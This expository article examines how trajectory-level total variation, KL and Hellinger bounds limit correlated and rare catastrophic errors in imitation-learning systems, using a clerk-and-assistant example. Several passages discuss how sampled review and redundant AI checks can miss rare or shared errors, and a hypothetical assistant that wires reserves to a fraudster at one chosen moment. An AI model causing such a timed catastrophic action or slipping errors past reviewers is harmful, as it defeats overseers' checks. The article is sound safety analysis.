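# What trajectory-level distributional bounds guarantee about correlated imitation errors

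## Imitators, trajectories and correlated errors

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. A human demonstrates a task, a computer stores what the human saw and did, and a training procedure fits a model to act the same way in the same circumstances. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces its use from early self-driving cars and helicopter flight to robot control, game-playing programs and text generation.

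An imitator rarely copies a human's behaviour perfectly. Trajectory-level distributional bounds are mathematical guarantees about the effects of the remaining errors. They compare how probable each complete run of behaviour, or trajectory, is under the human and under the imitator, and they limit how much more likely any outcome can become when the imitator takes over. They are mainly of interest for correlated errors, meaning errors that share a cause, lean the same way or occur together, because most everyday defences against mistakes assume that the mistakes are independent.

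### A clerk and a copy

Suppose a human clerk in a company's back office handles a long series of requests, such as refunds, changes of address, supplier invoices and complaints. For some months the company logs everything the clerk reads and types. It then trains an assistant, the imitator, on the log, and the assistant takes over the clerk's work.

Companies collect such logs. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reported that Meta had begun recording its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train models that operate computers, and that it loosened the rules after a staff petition. Later in June, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*, reported that Meta would pause the programme for an unknown period.

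At each step the imitator receives an observation (the next request, plus whatever came back from earlier replies) and takes an action (approve, refuse, forward, ask for a document). The history at a given step consists of all earlier observations and actions, in order, plus the newest observation. A policy assigns a probability to each available action for every possible history. It has to use probabilities because people vary. The same clerk may grant a borderline refund on Monday and refuse a nearly identical one on Thursday, and could not say what the odds were.

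The environment is everything that responds to actions, such as customers, suppliers and the payment system. Formally, it is a second rule, which gives the probability of each next observation after a given history and action. The human and the imitator must face the same environment, and its response must not depend on which of them acted. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) call this condition fairness in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. If customers write differently to the assistant because they know it is a machine, even a perfect copy of the clerk's behavior will lead to different events.

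A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every observation and action in order, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it. Say that the clerk's desk sees a thousand requests a quarter and that one run lasts a quarter; then H is 1,000. When a policy π acts in an environment μ, every possible trajectory τ has some probability, and these probabilities together form the trajectory distribution:

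$$P_\pi(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\mu(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here o, a and h stand for observation, action and history, and the first observation has nothing before it. The human and the imitator share every factor μ and differ only in the factors π. Much of the literature, including Foster and colleagues, lets the policy depend on a current "state" instead of a history. Cohen and colleagues point out that the two formulations agree if the state is the whole history.

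An event is any set of trajectories. "The company pays invoice 412 twice" is an event, and so is "more than thirty refunds go to people with no claim". An event need not happen at any particular step. Cohen and colleagues illustrate their method with a travel agent who picks restaurants for clients, each of whom wants a certain mix. A client leaves once the record of recommendations is over a hundred times more likely under some other taste than under the client's own, which may happen even if each recommendation was reasonable.

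### Learning from the log

Behaviour cloning is the most common way to build an imitator from stored records. It trains a model to predict the action that the clerk took after each history in the log. The training procedure searches a set of candidate policies, called the model class. The most basic version picks the candidate with the fewest wrong predictions per step. Log-loss behaviour cloning, which is widespread in practice, picks the candidate that gives the clerk's actions the highest likelihood. Language models learn in this way too. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as the special case in which the history is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of a word. The procedure does not require the clerk to be good at the job. It also trains the model on the clerk's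 histories, whereas the deployed assistant acts on histories that its own actions produce. A small early deviation can lead to situations absent from the log, where the predictions are worse, and in the worst case the total cost grows with the square of the horizon.

Realizability is the assumption that the model class contains the human's exact policy, meaning that some model in it reproduces the clerk's probabilities after every history. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee depends on this assumption, and they call it a main weakness of their result because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

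Misspecification means that realizability fails, so no model in the class matches the human. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the learner being unable to replicate the expert everywhere. This can happen because the clerk knows things that aren't in the log (a remark overheard in the corridor), because the model uses only the current request while the clerk remembers last month's, or because the model is too small for the behaviour it copies.

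### Four arrangements of the errors

Suppose the assistant gets one request in a hundred wrong, averaged over many quarters. To guard against errors, the company has a supervisor check a sample of the work, requires a second system to approve large payments, and averages several estimates for amounts that call for judgement. How well these defences work depends on how the errors are arranged, which the error rate doesn't determine.

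The errors may be independent slips, like typing mistakes, where a slip on one request makes a slip on the next neither more nor less likely. In this benign case, the supervisor can use the sample to judge the rest fairly. A second system with unrelated slips will seldom miss the same invoice, and estimates that are too high cancel estimates that are too low. The company can expect about ten spoiled requests a quarter and budget for them.

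A constant bias is worse. If the assistant reads every ambiguous claim slightly in the customer's favour, and each refund stays within the range that the supervisor tolerates, the supervisor finds nothing wrong while the gap between the total and what the clerk would have paid keeps growing. Averaging does not remove this error, because a shift common to all the estimates shifts their mean or median by the same amount.

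Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much shared errors limit the benefit of combining answers. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for rough estimates of quantities. Combining the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced error by a median of 1.7% relative to a single copy. Without a shift common to all the answers to a question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Three rounds of debate among the copies reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but did not change the shared error, so the copies mostly converged on the same wrong number. The models were small, and the shift differed from question to question, but all fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

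Errors may also occur together because they share a trigger. For example, a supplier changes its invoice form, and the assistant misreads every invoice on the new form. In an extreme case, the assistant handles every request correctly for ninety-nine quarters and gets every request wrong in the hundredth, which is still an average error rate of one in a hundred. Checks made before the trigger appears would find no errors. A second system is a safeguard only if the same trigger doesn't cause it to fail too, and there is a fair amount of evidence that different AI systems fail on the same things.

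*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more. So did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures, so buying a better second system may not make errors more independent. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. The errors of three models from different developers correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

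None of these models was trained to copy one particular person, so the figures do not apply directly to assistants trained on the clerk's log. Two such assistants would have even more in common, so their blind spots would probably overlap more. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), on the use of AI agents for safety research, makes a similar argument based on shared weights, data and training. It also argues that optimisation tends to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If that is right, a sample in which reviewers find no mistakes is weaker evidence than it seems.

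Finally, the assistant may make a single error at the worst moment. It handles 999 requests as the clerk would but, on the remaining one, wires the company's reserves to a fraudster. Its error rate of one in a thousand is the lowest of the four. A supervisor who reviews a small sample will almost certainly miss the payment, which also barely changes an average over the quarter.

Redundancy can fail here too. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post by michaelcohen (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case for learners that weigh many hypotheses about the human. Only one hypothesis is correct, and the learner faces a long series of potentially catastrophic decisions. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action, so a majority vote among the hypotheses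 would choose it.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think such timing is implausible in an imitator. They answer six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival. In one of these, a false explanation of the training data predicts human behaviour correctly until the moment when a wrong prediction does the most damage. Cohen and Hutter reply that this explanation is more complicated than a straightforward one, so a good predictor would give it little weight. Their reply concerns how likely such timing is, and if it did occur, a low error rate would not reveal it.

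### Comparing whole trajectories

An average error rate counts errors one step at a time, so it leaves out which errors occur together. A company that knows only that the rate is one in a hundred cannot tell whether to expect ten spoiled requests every quarter or one ruined quarter every twenty-five years. Testing separately for tilts, triggers and pairs of errors that coincide would not rule out every bad arrangement, because a thousand steps can combine in far too many ways to list, and the dangerous combination may never have occurred in testing.

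The proposed answer is to compare whole trajectories instead of single steps. A quarter of slightly generous refunds, a quarter in which every new invoice is misread, and a quarter with a single ruinous payment are each a set of trajectories, or an event. Each event has one probability when the clerk works the desk and another when the assistant does. If the two trajectory distributions are close enough, no event can be much more probable under the imitator than under the human, whatever pattern of errors would bring it about. Cohen and colleagues similarly describe the aim of imitation as making events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. Cohen and Hutter argue informally along the same lines that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human.

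*Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses a simpler score for a whole run, the probability that a policy deviates from the expert anywhere in the trajectory. One deviation counts as much as a hundred, so the score includes a single error at the worst moment. This works well when the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. But if the expert is a clerk who grants some borderline refunds and refuses others, a different choice on a given day may not be an error, so we have to compare probabilities rather than individual choices.

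Keeping the assistant's distribution over trajectories close to the human's protects only against what the human would rarely do. If the clerk pays a fraudulent invoice once a year, a faithful assistant will do so about as often. Closeness over whole trajectories is also a much stronger requirement than a low error rate, because tiny differences in the action probabilities at each step can accumulate over a thousand steps until the two distributions barely overlap. Whether training can meet this requirement depends a good deal on whether the model class includes a model that acts as the clerk does.

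## Why closeness in total variation bounds every event

Comparing the clerk with the assistant over whole trajectories requires a number for how far apart two trajectory distributions are. Let P be the distribution when the clerk works the desk and Q the distribution when the assistant does. The total variation distance between them, TV for short, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It also equals half the sum of the differences over single trajectories:

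$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{B}\,|Q(B)-P(B)|=\tfrac12\sum_{\tau}|Q(\tau)-P(\tau)|$$

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no trajectory can occur under both. For every event B,

$$Q(B)\le P(B)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the clerk pays some invoice twice in 2% of quarters and the TV distance is 0.01, the assistant does so in at most 3% of quarters. The inequality also limits how much rarer good outcomes can be under the assistant, because the absence of a good outcome is an event too. If the clerk catches a certain kind of fraud in 95% of quarters, the assistant catches it in at least 94%.

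### The proof, and where independence would have come in

The bound follows directly from the definition of TV as a maximum over events. We still need to show that this maximum equals half the sum of the absolute differences over trajectories. Let A be the set of trajectories that are more probable under the assistant (Q) than under the clerk (P). The excess probability of an event B is the sum of Q(τ) − P(τ) over the trajectories in B. Removing the trajectories outside A cannot lower this sum, since none of them contributes a positive amount, and adding the rest of A cannot lower it either, since each of those contributes a positive amount. So no event has a larger excess than A. Both distributions sum to 1, so Q's surplus on A equals its deficit elsewhere, and the surplus is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences.

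Suppose only three kinds of quarter were possible. The clerk produces a clean quarter with probability 0.90, a quarter with a few wrong refunds with probability 0.10, and never a ruinous one. The assistant's probabilities are 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01. The assistant's probability is higher than the clerk's by 0.01 for wrong refunds and by 0.01 for a ruinous quarter, so the TV is 0.02. The event with the largest gap is "something goes wrong", which includes both outcomes.

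This argument treats each trajectory as a single item with a single probability, however its errors are arranged, so it doesn't require errors at different steps to be independent. Independence would matter if we calculated the probability of an event from error rates at separate steps. For example, a clerk who errs on 1% of requests gets through a hundred of them without an error in 0.99^100, or about 37%, of runs, but only if the errors are independent. The usual estimates that make a long string of errors look astronomically unlikely also rely on independence or a weaker substitute. Without any such assumption, we can still add up the error rates, but a hundred steps at 1% each only tell us that the probability of at least one error is at most 100%, which is uninformative.

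The product formula for the probability of a trajectory holds under any pattern of dependence between steps, because the factor for each step is a probability given the entire history so far.

One value of TV covers all events at once. If several harms can't occur in the same run, their excess probabilities add up to at most the TV, because "one of these harms occurs" is itself an event. The total can exceed the TV when harms can coincide. With a TV of 0.01, one quarter in a hundred might contain a double payment, a data leak and a missed tax deadline, each one percentage point more frequent than under the clerk.

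The bound applies only to events whose occurrence can be determined from the trajectory, such as "the company pays invoice 412 twice." If the clerk's choices vary from day to day, the bound doesn't cover "the assistant does something that the clerk would not have done," because that event compares the run with another run that never took place.

### Losses and later consequences

The bound on events extends to any loss with a known ceiling. Let L(τ) be the loss in a run, between 0 and M. Then

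$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\le \mathbb{E}_P[L]+M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

This is because an expected loss equals the area under the curve that plots the probability of a loss greater than x, for x from 0 to M. Each point on the curve is the probability of an event, so the assistant's curve is at most TV above the clerk's. If the worst possible quarter costs €2 million and the TV is 0.01, the expected loss per quarter rises by at most €20,000. Rohatgi and colleagues apply an inequality of this type to generated text, using a score between 0 and 1 for the coherence of a passage or the correctness of a proof or program.

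Someone who worries about bad quarters may prefer the average loss over the worst 5% of them, but this figure is more sensitive. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes can shift by up to 1/α times a distance between the two distributions, and that distance is at most M times the TV. With the figures above, the average loss over the worst 5% of quarters could rise by as much as €400,000.

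If the loss is unbounded, a small TV does not bound its expected value. Cohen and colleagues think this matters in practice because people tolerate one-in-ten mishaps but keep truly devastating events well below 1%, so the rarer an event is under human control, the worse it may be. Cohen and colleagues would worry far more about a rise from one in a billion to 1% than about a rise from 1% to 2%. Both rises are about one percentage point, so they are practically equal in TV, which is a good reason to look for other bounds on events that the human makes very rare.

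A further extension concerns anything that someone computes from the trajectory, such as the number of refunds, the quarterly total, an auditor's verdict, or a list of the steps at which errors occurred. For any such function f,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(f(P),f(Q)\big)\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where f(P) and f(Q) are the distributions of the result under the clerk and the assistant. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds because every statement about the result is also a statement about the trajectory. "The total exceeds €1 million", for instance, describes a set of trajectories. If f lists the errors at all thousand steps, the inequality covers their joint distribution, including every correlation between them. The function may also involve chance, as when an auditor draws a random sample, provided that the draw doesn't depend on who produced the run.

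The same inequality bounds harm that occurs after the last step. For example, a supplier may sue a year later over how the desk handled its invoices. If everyone involved responds only to what happened and not to who did it, whether the supplier sues is a random function of the trajectory, so the probability of a lawsuit is at most TV higher under the assistant. If the assistant is still working at the desk during that year, the trajectory must include the year, and the TV must be measured over that longer trajectory.

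The TV between summaries can be much smaller than the TV between trajectories. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the trajectory can be reconstructed from the summary. Lazzati and Metelli construct a reward whose total has this property for one of their proofs. The reward assigns a different power of ten to each combination of step, state and action, so the digits of the total determine the entire trajectory, and the TV between totals equals the TV between trajectories.

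### Two runs generated together

TV is also the smallest probability with which two records of a quarter can differ when they are generated together, one with the clerk's probabilities and one with the assistant's. A procedure that generates two random objects together is called a coupling. It must give each object the right distribution on its own, but it can make them depend on each other in any way.

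The two records differ whenever the assistant's falls in B and the clerk's does not, so the probability that they differ is at least Q(B) − P(B) for every event B. The largest of these lower bounds is TV, and the following procedure reaches it. Each trajectory's overlap is the smaller of its two probabilities, and the overlaps add up to 1 − TV. With probability 1 − TV, the procedure draws one trajectory in proportion to the overlaps and uses it for both records. Otherwise it draws the clerk's record from the trajectories more probable under the clerk and the assistant's from those more probable under the assistant, each in proportion to the surplus over the overlap. Adding overlap and surplus gives back P(τ) for the clerk and Q(τ) for the assistant.

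With a TV of 0.01, one can picture 99 quarters in 100 as identical to the clerk's, down to the last keystroke. Any additional harm has to happen in the remaining one, whether it comes from a bias, a shared trigger or a single terrible payment. This also gives a meaning to "the assistant did something that the clerk would not have done", an event whose probability under the best coupling is the TV.

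This works only if the two runs share their randomness. Foster and colleagues use a stricter score in one of their proofs. At each state in a run, the human and the imitator draw actions independently, and the score is the probability that the draws differ at least once. When the human always acts the same way in the same situation, this score lets them avoid the usual growth of errors with the horizon. But if a clerk slips at random on 1% of requests and an exact duplicate slips independently, the two disagree on about 2% of requests. They therefore disagree at least once in about 86% of runs of a hundred requests, although the TV between them is zero.

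Nobody could run the best coupling in a real office, since it requires the probability of every possible quarter under both policies.

### A judge who sees one run

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the clerk or the assistant works for a quarter, and a judge who reads the full record must say which of them produced it. Cryptographers call such a judge a distinguisher. The records on which the judge answers "assistant" form a set of trajectories, which is an event. The judge's advantage is the probability of that answer when the assistant did the work, minus its probability when the clerk did. By the bound on events, this advantage cannot exceed TV, whatever the judge's skill, computing power or knowledge of the two policies. The best judge answers "assistant" exactly when the record is more probable under the assistant, and is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. At a TV of 0.01 that is 50.5%,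 compared with 50% for guessing.

The dissatisfied clients in Cohen and colleagues' travel-agency example are judges of this kind. They hardly ever leave the human agent, so they could leave an imitator only slightly more often if its total variation distance from the human is small. In twenty simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the human for help about 487 times per run and lost no client.

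A judge's failure to tell the two distributions apart does not prove that they are close, because a better judge may succeed. This limits the use of distinguishers as tests of closeness.

More records also help the judge. If twenty quarters are independent and each has a TV of 0.01, coupling them one at a time makes all twenty pairs agree with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the judge's advantage over twenty records can be as high as 18%. Likewise, a company that accepts a one-point increase in the risk of ruin per quarter accepts an increase of up to eighteen points over five years.

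### Spending the whole distance on one event

An imitator can put its entire TV on the worst possible event. For example, an assistant might toss a biased coin before its first request. With probability 0.99, it then acts exactly as the clerk would for the whole quarter. With probability 0.01, it wires the company's reserves to a stranger, which the clerk would never do. The TV and the probability of ruin are both 0.01, so no sharper bound can hold for all events and all imitators at that distance.

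A seemingly small TV may therefore be useless for safety. Guaranteeing that the added risk of ruin stays below one in a million, from this bound alone, requires a TV below one in a million over the whole horizon. Harmless differences, such as a slightly different habit of greeting customers, also count toward that TV.

Rohatgi and colleagues express the same tightness in terms of reward. A reward function pays an amount at each step that depends on the current state and action, and J(π; r), the value of a policy π, is the expected total. Consider all reward functions r whose total over a run lies between 0 and 1. Writing π\* for the human's policy and π̂ for the imitator's, Rohatgi and colleagues state that

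$$\max_{r}\,\{J(\pi^*;r)-J(\hat\pi;r)\}=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

and credit the observation to Foster and colleagues. In words, the most that the imitator can fall short of the human, under the least favourable reward, is exactly the TV. It can't be more, by the bound on losses with M = 1. To see that it can be as much, let the reward be 1 at the last step if the run belongs to the trajectories that the human produces more often than the imitator does, and 0 otherwise.

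The identity requires the environment to be accretive, meaning that each state determines all the earlier states and actions. A reward at one step can depend only on the state and action at that step, so it can single out a whole trajectory only if the last state records everything before it. Text generation is accretive because the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. If the state at the clerk's desk were only the current request, the imitator still could not lose more than the TV, but its worst loss might be less than the TV.

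For a designer who doesn't know which outcomes the human cares about, the identity makes guarding against every possible reward equivalent to learning the human's trajectory distribution.

### A hundred steps with the same error rate

Matching the human at each step separately gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a human slips independently with probability 1% at each of 100 steps, while an imitator slips on all 100 steps with probability 1% and otherwise never slips.

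| | Human | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a slip at any given step | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of slips | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of that number | about 1 | about 10 |
| Slips at both of two given steps | 0.01% | 1% |
| No slips in the run | about 37% | 99% |
| Fifty or more slips | about 6 × 10⁻⁷² | 1% |

Both have the same marginal distribution of actions at each step, which is the distribution averaged over everything that may have happened before. An evaluator who compares error rates step by step therefore finds no difference, over any number of runs. Yet the probability of fifty or more slips in a run goes from practically zero to one in a hundred.

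The trajectory distributions are far apart, with a TV of about 0.63. Only two trajectories are more probable under the imitator: the one with no slips, by 0.99 − 0.366, and the one with nothing but slips, by 0.01. The TV is the sum of these two differences. A judge achieves this advantage by answering "imitator" whenever a record shows either no slips or a hundred.

Almost all of that distance comes from clean runs, which are harmless. The bound would allow the imitator to reach fifty slips in 63% of runs, while the true figure is 1%. A large TV makes the guarantee weak, but it is not by itself evidence of danger. A different imitator might copy the human exactly in 99% of runs and slip at every step in the remaining 1%. Disaster is just as probable, but the TV is only 0.01 because this imitator also reproduces the human's ordinary scattered slips. Its error rate per step is 1.99%, so counting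 errors would reveal a problem in this case, even though the trajectory distributions are much closer.

Comparing marginals fails because it averages over histories. From the second step on, the all-or-nothing imitator always slips if it slipped on the previous step and never slips otherwise, while the human slips with probability 1% whatever the history. Distances between action distributions given the same history therefore capture this difference, and bounds on trajectories can be built from them.

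The same difference appears in couplings, which are ways of generating the two runs together. For any single step, some coupling makes the runs agree at that step with certainty. But each step needs a different coupling, and no single coupling makes the runs agree at all hundred steps with probability above 37%.

Robotics researchers have to choose between these two standards. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) analyse robots that learn from human demonstrations. Positions and forces are continuous, so they count two runs as agreeing at a step if they differ by less than a small tolerance. Their main measure, the marginal imitation loss, uses the best coupling for each time step separately and takes the probability of disagreement at the worst step. The all-or-nothing imitator would have zero loss if the slips left no trace in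 later states. Block and colleagues state that this measure controls bounded costs that vary smoothly and add up over time steps. These include the total number of slips, but not whether a single run contains fifty or more. They also prove that the joint distributions are close, under stronger conditions that they show are necessary.

Joint closeness matters for human demonstrators because people commit to a plan. In an example from Block and colleagues, a demonstrator steers around an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and each action depends on the side already chosen. Suppose there are two obstacles in a row, and the human passes the first on the left half the time and always passes the second on the same side as the first. A robot that picks a side independently at each obstacle can pass each on the left as often as the human does, but in half its runs it will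 cross from one side to the other between the obstacles, which the human never does.

### Matching how often each action occurs

A large family of imitation methods matches something coarser than the distribution at each step, the average frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state. Researchers call these frequencies the occupancy measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, give a typical definition:

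$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

where γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. Their method trains a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the imitator's, and rewards the imitator for pairs that look like the expert's. The discriminator is a judge, but it sees one state-action pair at a time and never a whole run. On the hundred-step example, with the current request as the state and slips spread evenly over the kinds of request, it could do no better than chance.

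Matching frequencies is sensible because the expected total of any reward that depends on the current state and action is a weighted sum of those frequencies, whether or not the steps are independent. Equal frequencies therefore give equal expected totals for every such reward. Chen and colleagues bound the imitator's loss of expected reward by a multiple of the TV between the two occupancy measures, plus a term for errors in a learned model of the environment. Such methods also work well in practice. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) notes large improvements over behaviour cloning when demonstrations are few.

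It adds that these methods depend on a one-to-one relationship between a policy and its state-action distribution. This relationship fails for policies with memory. Lazzati and Metelli recall the standard result that every policy, however much it depends on the past, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state and step. Matching frequencies can't distinguish the two, even with unlimited data.

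Lazzati and Metelli give a three-step example that can be translated to the clerk's desk. A lottery gives half of all customers a voucher. The clerk later makes a goodwill payment of the same value to exactly those customers who received no voucher, so everyone ends up with one benefit. The memoryless counterpart pays half the customers at random. Its frequencies and average benefit match the clerk's, but a quarter of the customers get nothing and a quarter get two benefits. Lazzati and Metelli compare the resulting distribution of benefits with the clerk's using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which outcomes must shift to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is one half for every memoryless policy.

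In their simulations, more data did not close the gap between the imitator's and the expert's distributions of total reward. They generated 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five steps, each with an expert whose actions depended on the past. Behaviour cloning with memoryless policies had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.099 after 20 demonstrations, 0.069 after 1,000 and 0.068 after 10,000. A variant that also tracked the reward collected so far reached 0.005. When the experts had no memory, ordinary behaviour cloning reached 0.003, the best of all the methods, so the policies' lack of memory explains the gap.

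These results also explain why two different statements about the worst case over rewards are both correct. Lazzati and Metelli write that doing as well as the expert under every possible reward essentially comes down to matching the occupancy measure, whereas Rohatgi and colleagues equate the worst case with the TV between trajectories. The statements differ in what the state contains. If it contains only the current situation, no reward can depend on a pattern that spans several steps, so matching frequencies is enough. A reward can depend on any pattern when the state is the whole history, and the frequencies at the last step are then the probabilities of complete trajectories.

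Learning to match a human's distribution over whole trajectories can take a very large number of demonstrations when the human's behaviour may depend on the past in arbitrary ways. Lazzati and Metelli prove that for some environments with S states and H steps, (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations are not enough. With 11 states and 10 steps, that is just under a billion. Given that many demonstrations, for any learning method there is still some human whose trajectory distribution it misses by an average TV of at least 0.18, even if the method knows exactly how the environment works.

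## What KL and Hellinger bounds say about events the human rarely causes

Suppose the clerk would wire the company's reserves to a fraudster in one fiscal quarter in a million. At a total variation distance of 0.01, the additive bound allows the assistant to do so in one quarter in a hundred, ten thousand times as often. Distances built on ratios of probabilities can give tighter bounds, but how much tighter depends on the direction of the ratio, and ordinary training controls the less useful direction.

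### Two directions of KL, and the Hellinger distance

As before, P is the trajectory distribution under the clerk and Q the one under the assistant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the expected logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and it has two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{imitator}\,\|\,\text{human})=\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\ln\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)}$$

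KL(human‖imitator) is the average evidence, in nats, that a full record provides for the clerk over the assistant when the clerk did the work. Each nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. This divergence is infinite if the clerk sometimes does something that the assistant never does. KL(imitator‖human) is the average evidence for the assistant when the assistant did the work, and it is infinite if the assistant sometimes does something that the clerk never does.

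The squared Hellinger distance treats the two sides alike and is always finite:

$$H^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\big)^2$$

It runs from 0 to 2 in this convention, which Foster and colleagues also use. Some sources, including *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018), halve it, so their constants differ.

### Reducing a trajectory to "B happened or not"

All three quantities, like TV, have the form Σ Q(τ) f(P(τ)/Q(τ)) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Suppose we record only whether B happened in a run. The ratio P(B)/Q(B) is the Q-weighted average of P(τ)/Q(τ) over the trajectories in B. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so discarding the other details cannot increase the divergence. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive a family of inequalities from this step, which reduces any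 problem about events to a comparison of two Bernoulli distributions.

Write p for P(B) and q for Q(B). For the first direction of KL, the step gives

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$$

When p is tiny, the first term is close to zero and the second is close to −ln(1 − q), so the assistant's probability q is at most about 1 − e^(−KL). If p is one in a million and the divergence is 0.1 nats, this limit is about 0.095.

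For the other direction, p and q change places:

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\text{imitator}\,\|\,\text{human})$$

The limit now depends on how rare the event is, because the divergence weights q, the assistant's probability of B, by ln(q/p). At q = 0.012, the first term is about 0.113 and the second about −0.012, so their sum reaches the allowed 0.1 nats. The limit on q is therefore about 0.012, an eighth of the previous one.

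For the Hellinger distance, we can drop the term for "B did not happen" to get (√q − √p)² ≤ H², so q ≤ (√p + H)². When p is near zero, a squared distance of 0.1 allows q to be about 0.1.

These limits are the tightest that can be derived from the divergence alone. If B depends on a single action, such as a transfer at the first request, an assistant can raise the probability of that action from p to q and otherwise copy the clerk exactly. Its divergence then equals the left-hand side.

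A common alternative is to convert KL into TV and add the result to p. Two standard inequalities do this, and both hold for either direction of KL:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}}\quad\text{(Pinsker)},\qquad \mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}\quad\text{(Bretagnolle–Huber)}$$

At a KL of 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.22 and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives 0.31. Pinsker's bound is tighter up to about 1.59 nats. From 2 nats on, it is at least 1 and rules nothing out, whereas the Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 for every finite KL (0.975 at 3 nats).

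Pinsker's inequality is loose here because it also has to hold for events of middling probability, which a small divergence can shift a lot. About 0.1 nats is enough to raise an event's probability from 39% to 61%. The bound becomes proportionally looser as the divergence shrinks. At 0.0001 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the imitator a probability of 0.7% for an event that the clerk practically never causes, while the direct calculation with KL(human‖imitator) allows about 0.01%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined version that recovers most of the difference. When q exceeds p, the divergence between the two coins is at least (q − p)²/(2q), so for very rare events q is at most about twice the KL.

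### The direction that training controls

The coin-tossing assistant wires the reserves to a stranger in 1% of quarters and otherwise copies the clerk. KL(human‖imitator) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. KL(imitator‖human) is infinite, because the clerk would never make that transfer. Requiring KL(imitator‖human) to be small therefore rules this assistant out, but requiring KL(human‖imitator) to be small does not.

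The second direction also has a weakness, though a milder one, because it can stay small when the assistant drops something the clerk rarely does. If the clerk uses a form of greeting in 1% of quarters and the assistant never uses it, KL(imitator‖human) is only 0.01. Dropping a safeguard can have a much larger effect. Suppose fraud occurs in 1% of quarters, and the clerk always reports it while the assistant never does. Unreported fraud then has probability zero under the clerk and 1% under the assistant, so KL(imitator‖human) is again infinite.

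Log-loss behaviour cloning works in the first direction, KL(human‖imitator). It picks the policy with the highest likelihood, which is the one with the lowest average −ln Q(τ) over the recorded runs. The expected value of that average is KL(human‖imitator) plus the clerk's own entropy, which doesn't depend on the policy. Because the log contains only what the clerk did, putting probability on things the clerk never does lowers a policy's likelihood only by leaving less probability for everything else, and this effect is small. Over a hundred logged quarters, a 1% chance of ruin per quarter lowers the likelihood of the log by a factor of about 2.7, which is weak evidence against a policy.

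Even KL(human‖imitator) is hard to guarantee from a finite log. A single kind of run can make it very large if the imitator gives that run almost no probability, and the run may be too rare to appear in the log. Foster and colleagues therefore state their guarantee for log-loss behaviour cloning in squared Hellinger distance, which no single kind of run can inflate this way.

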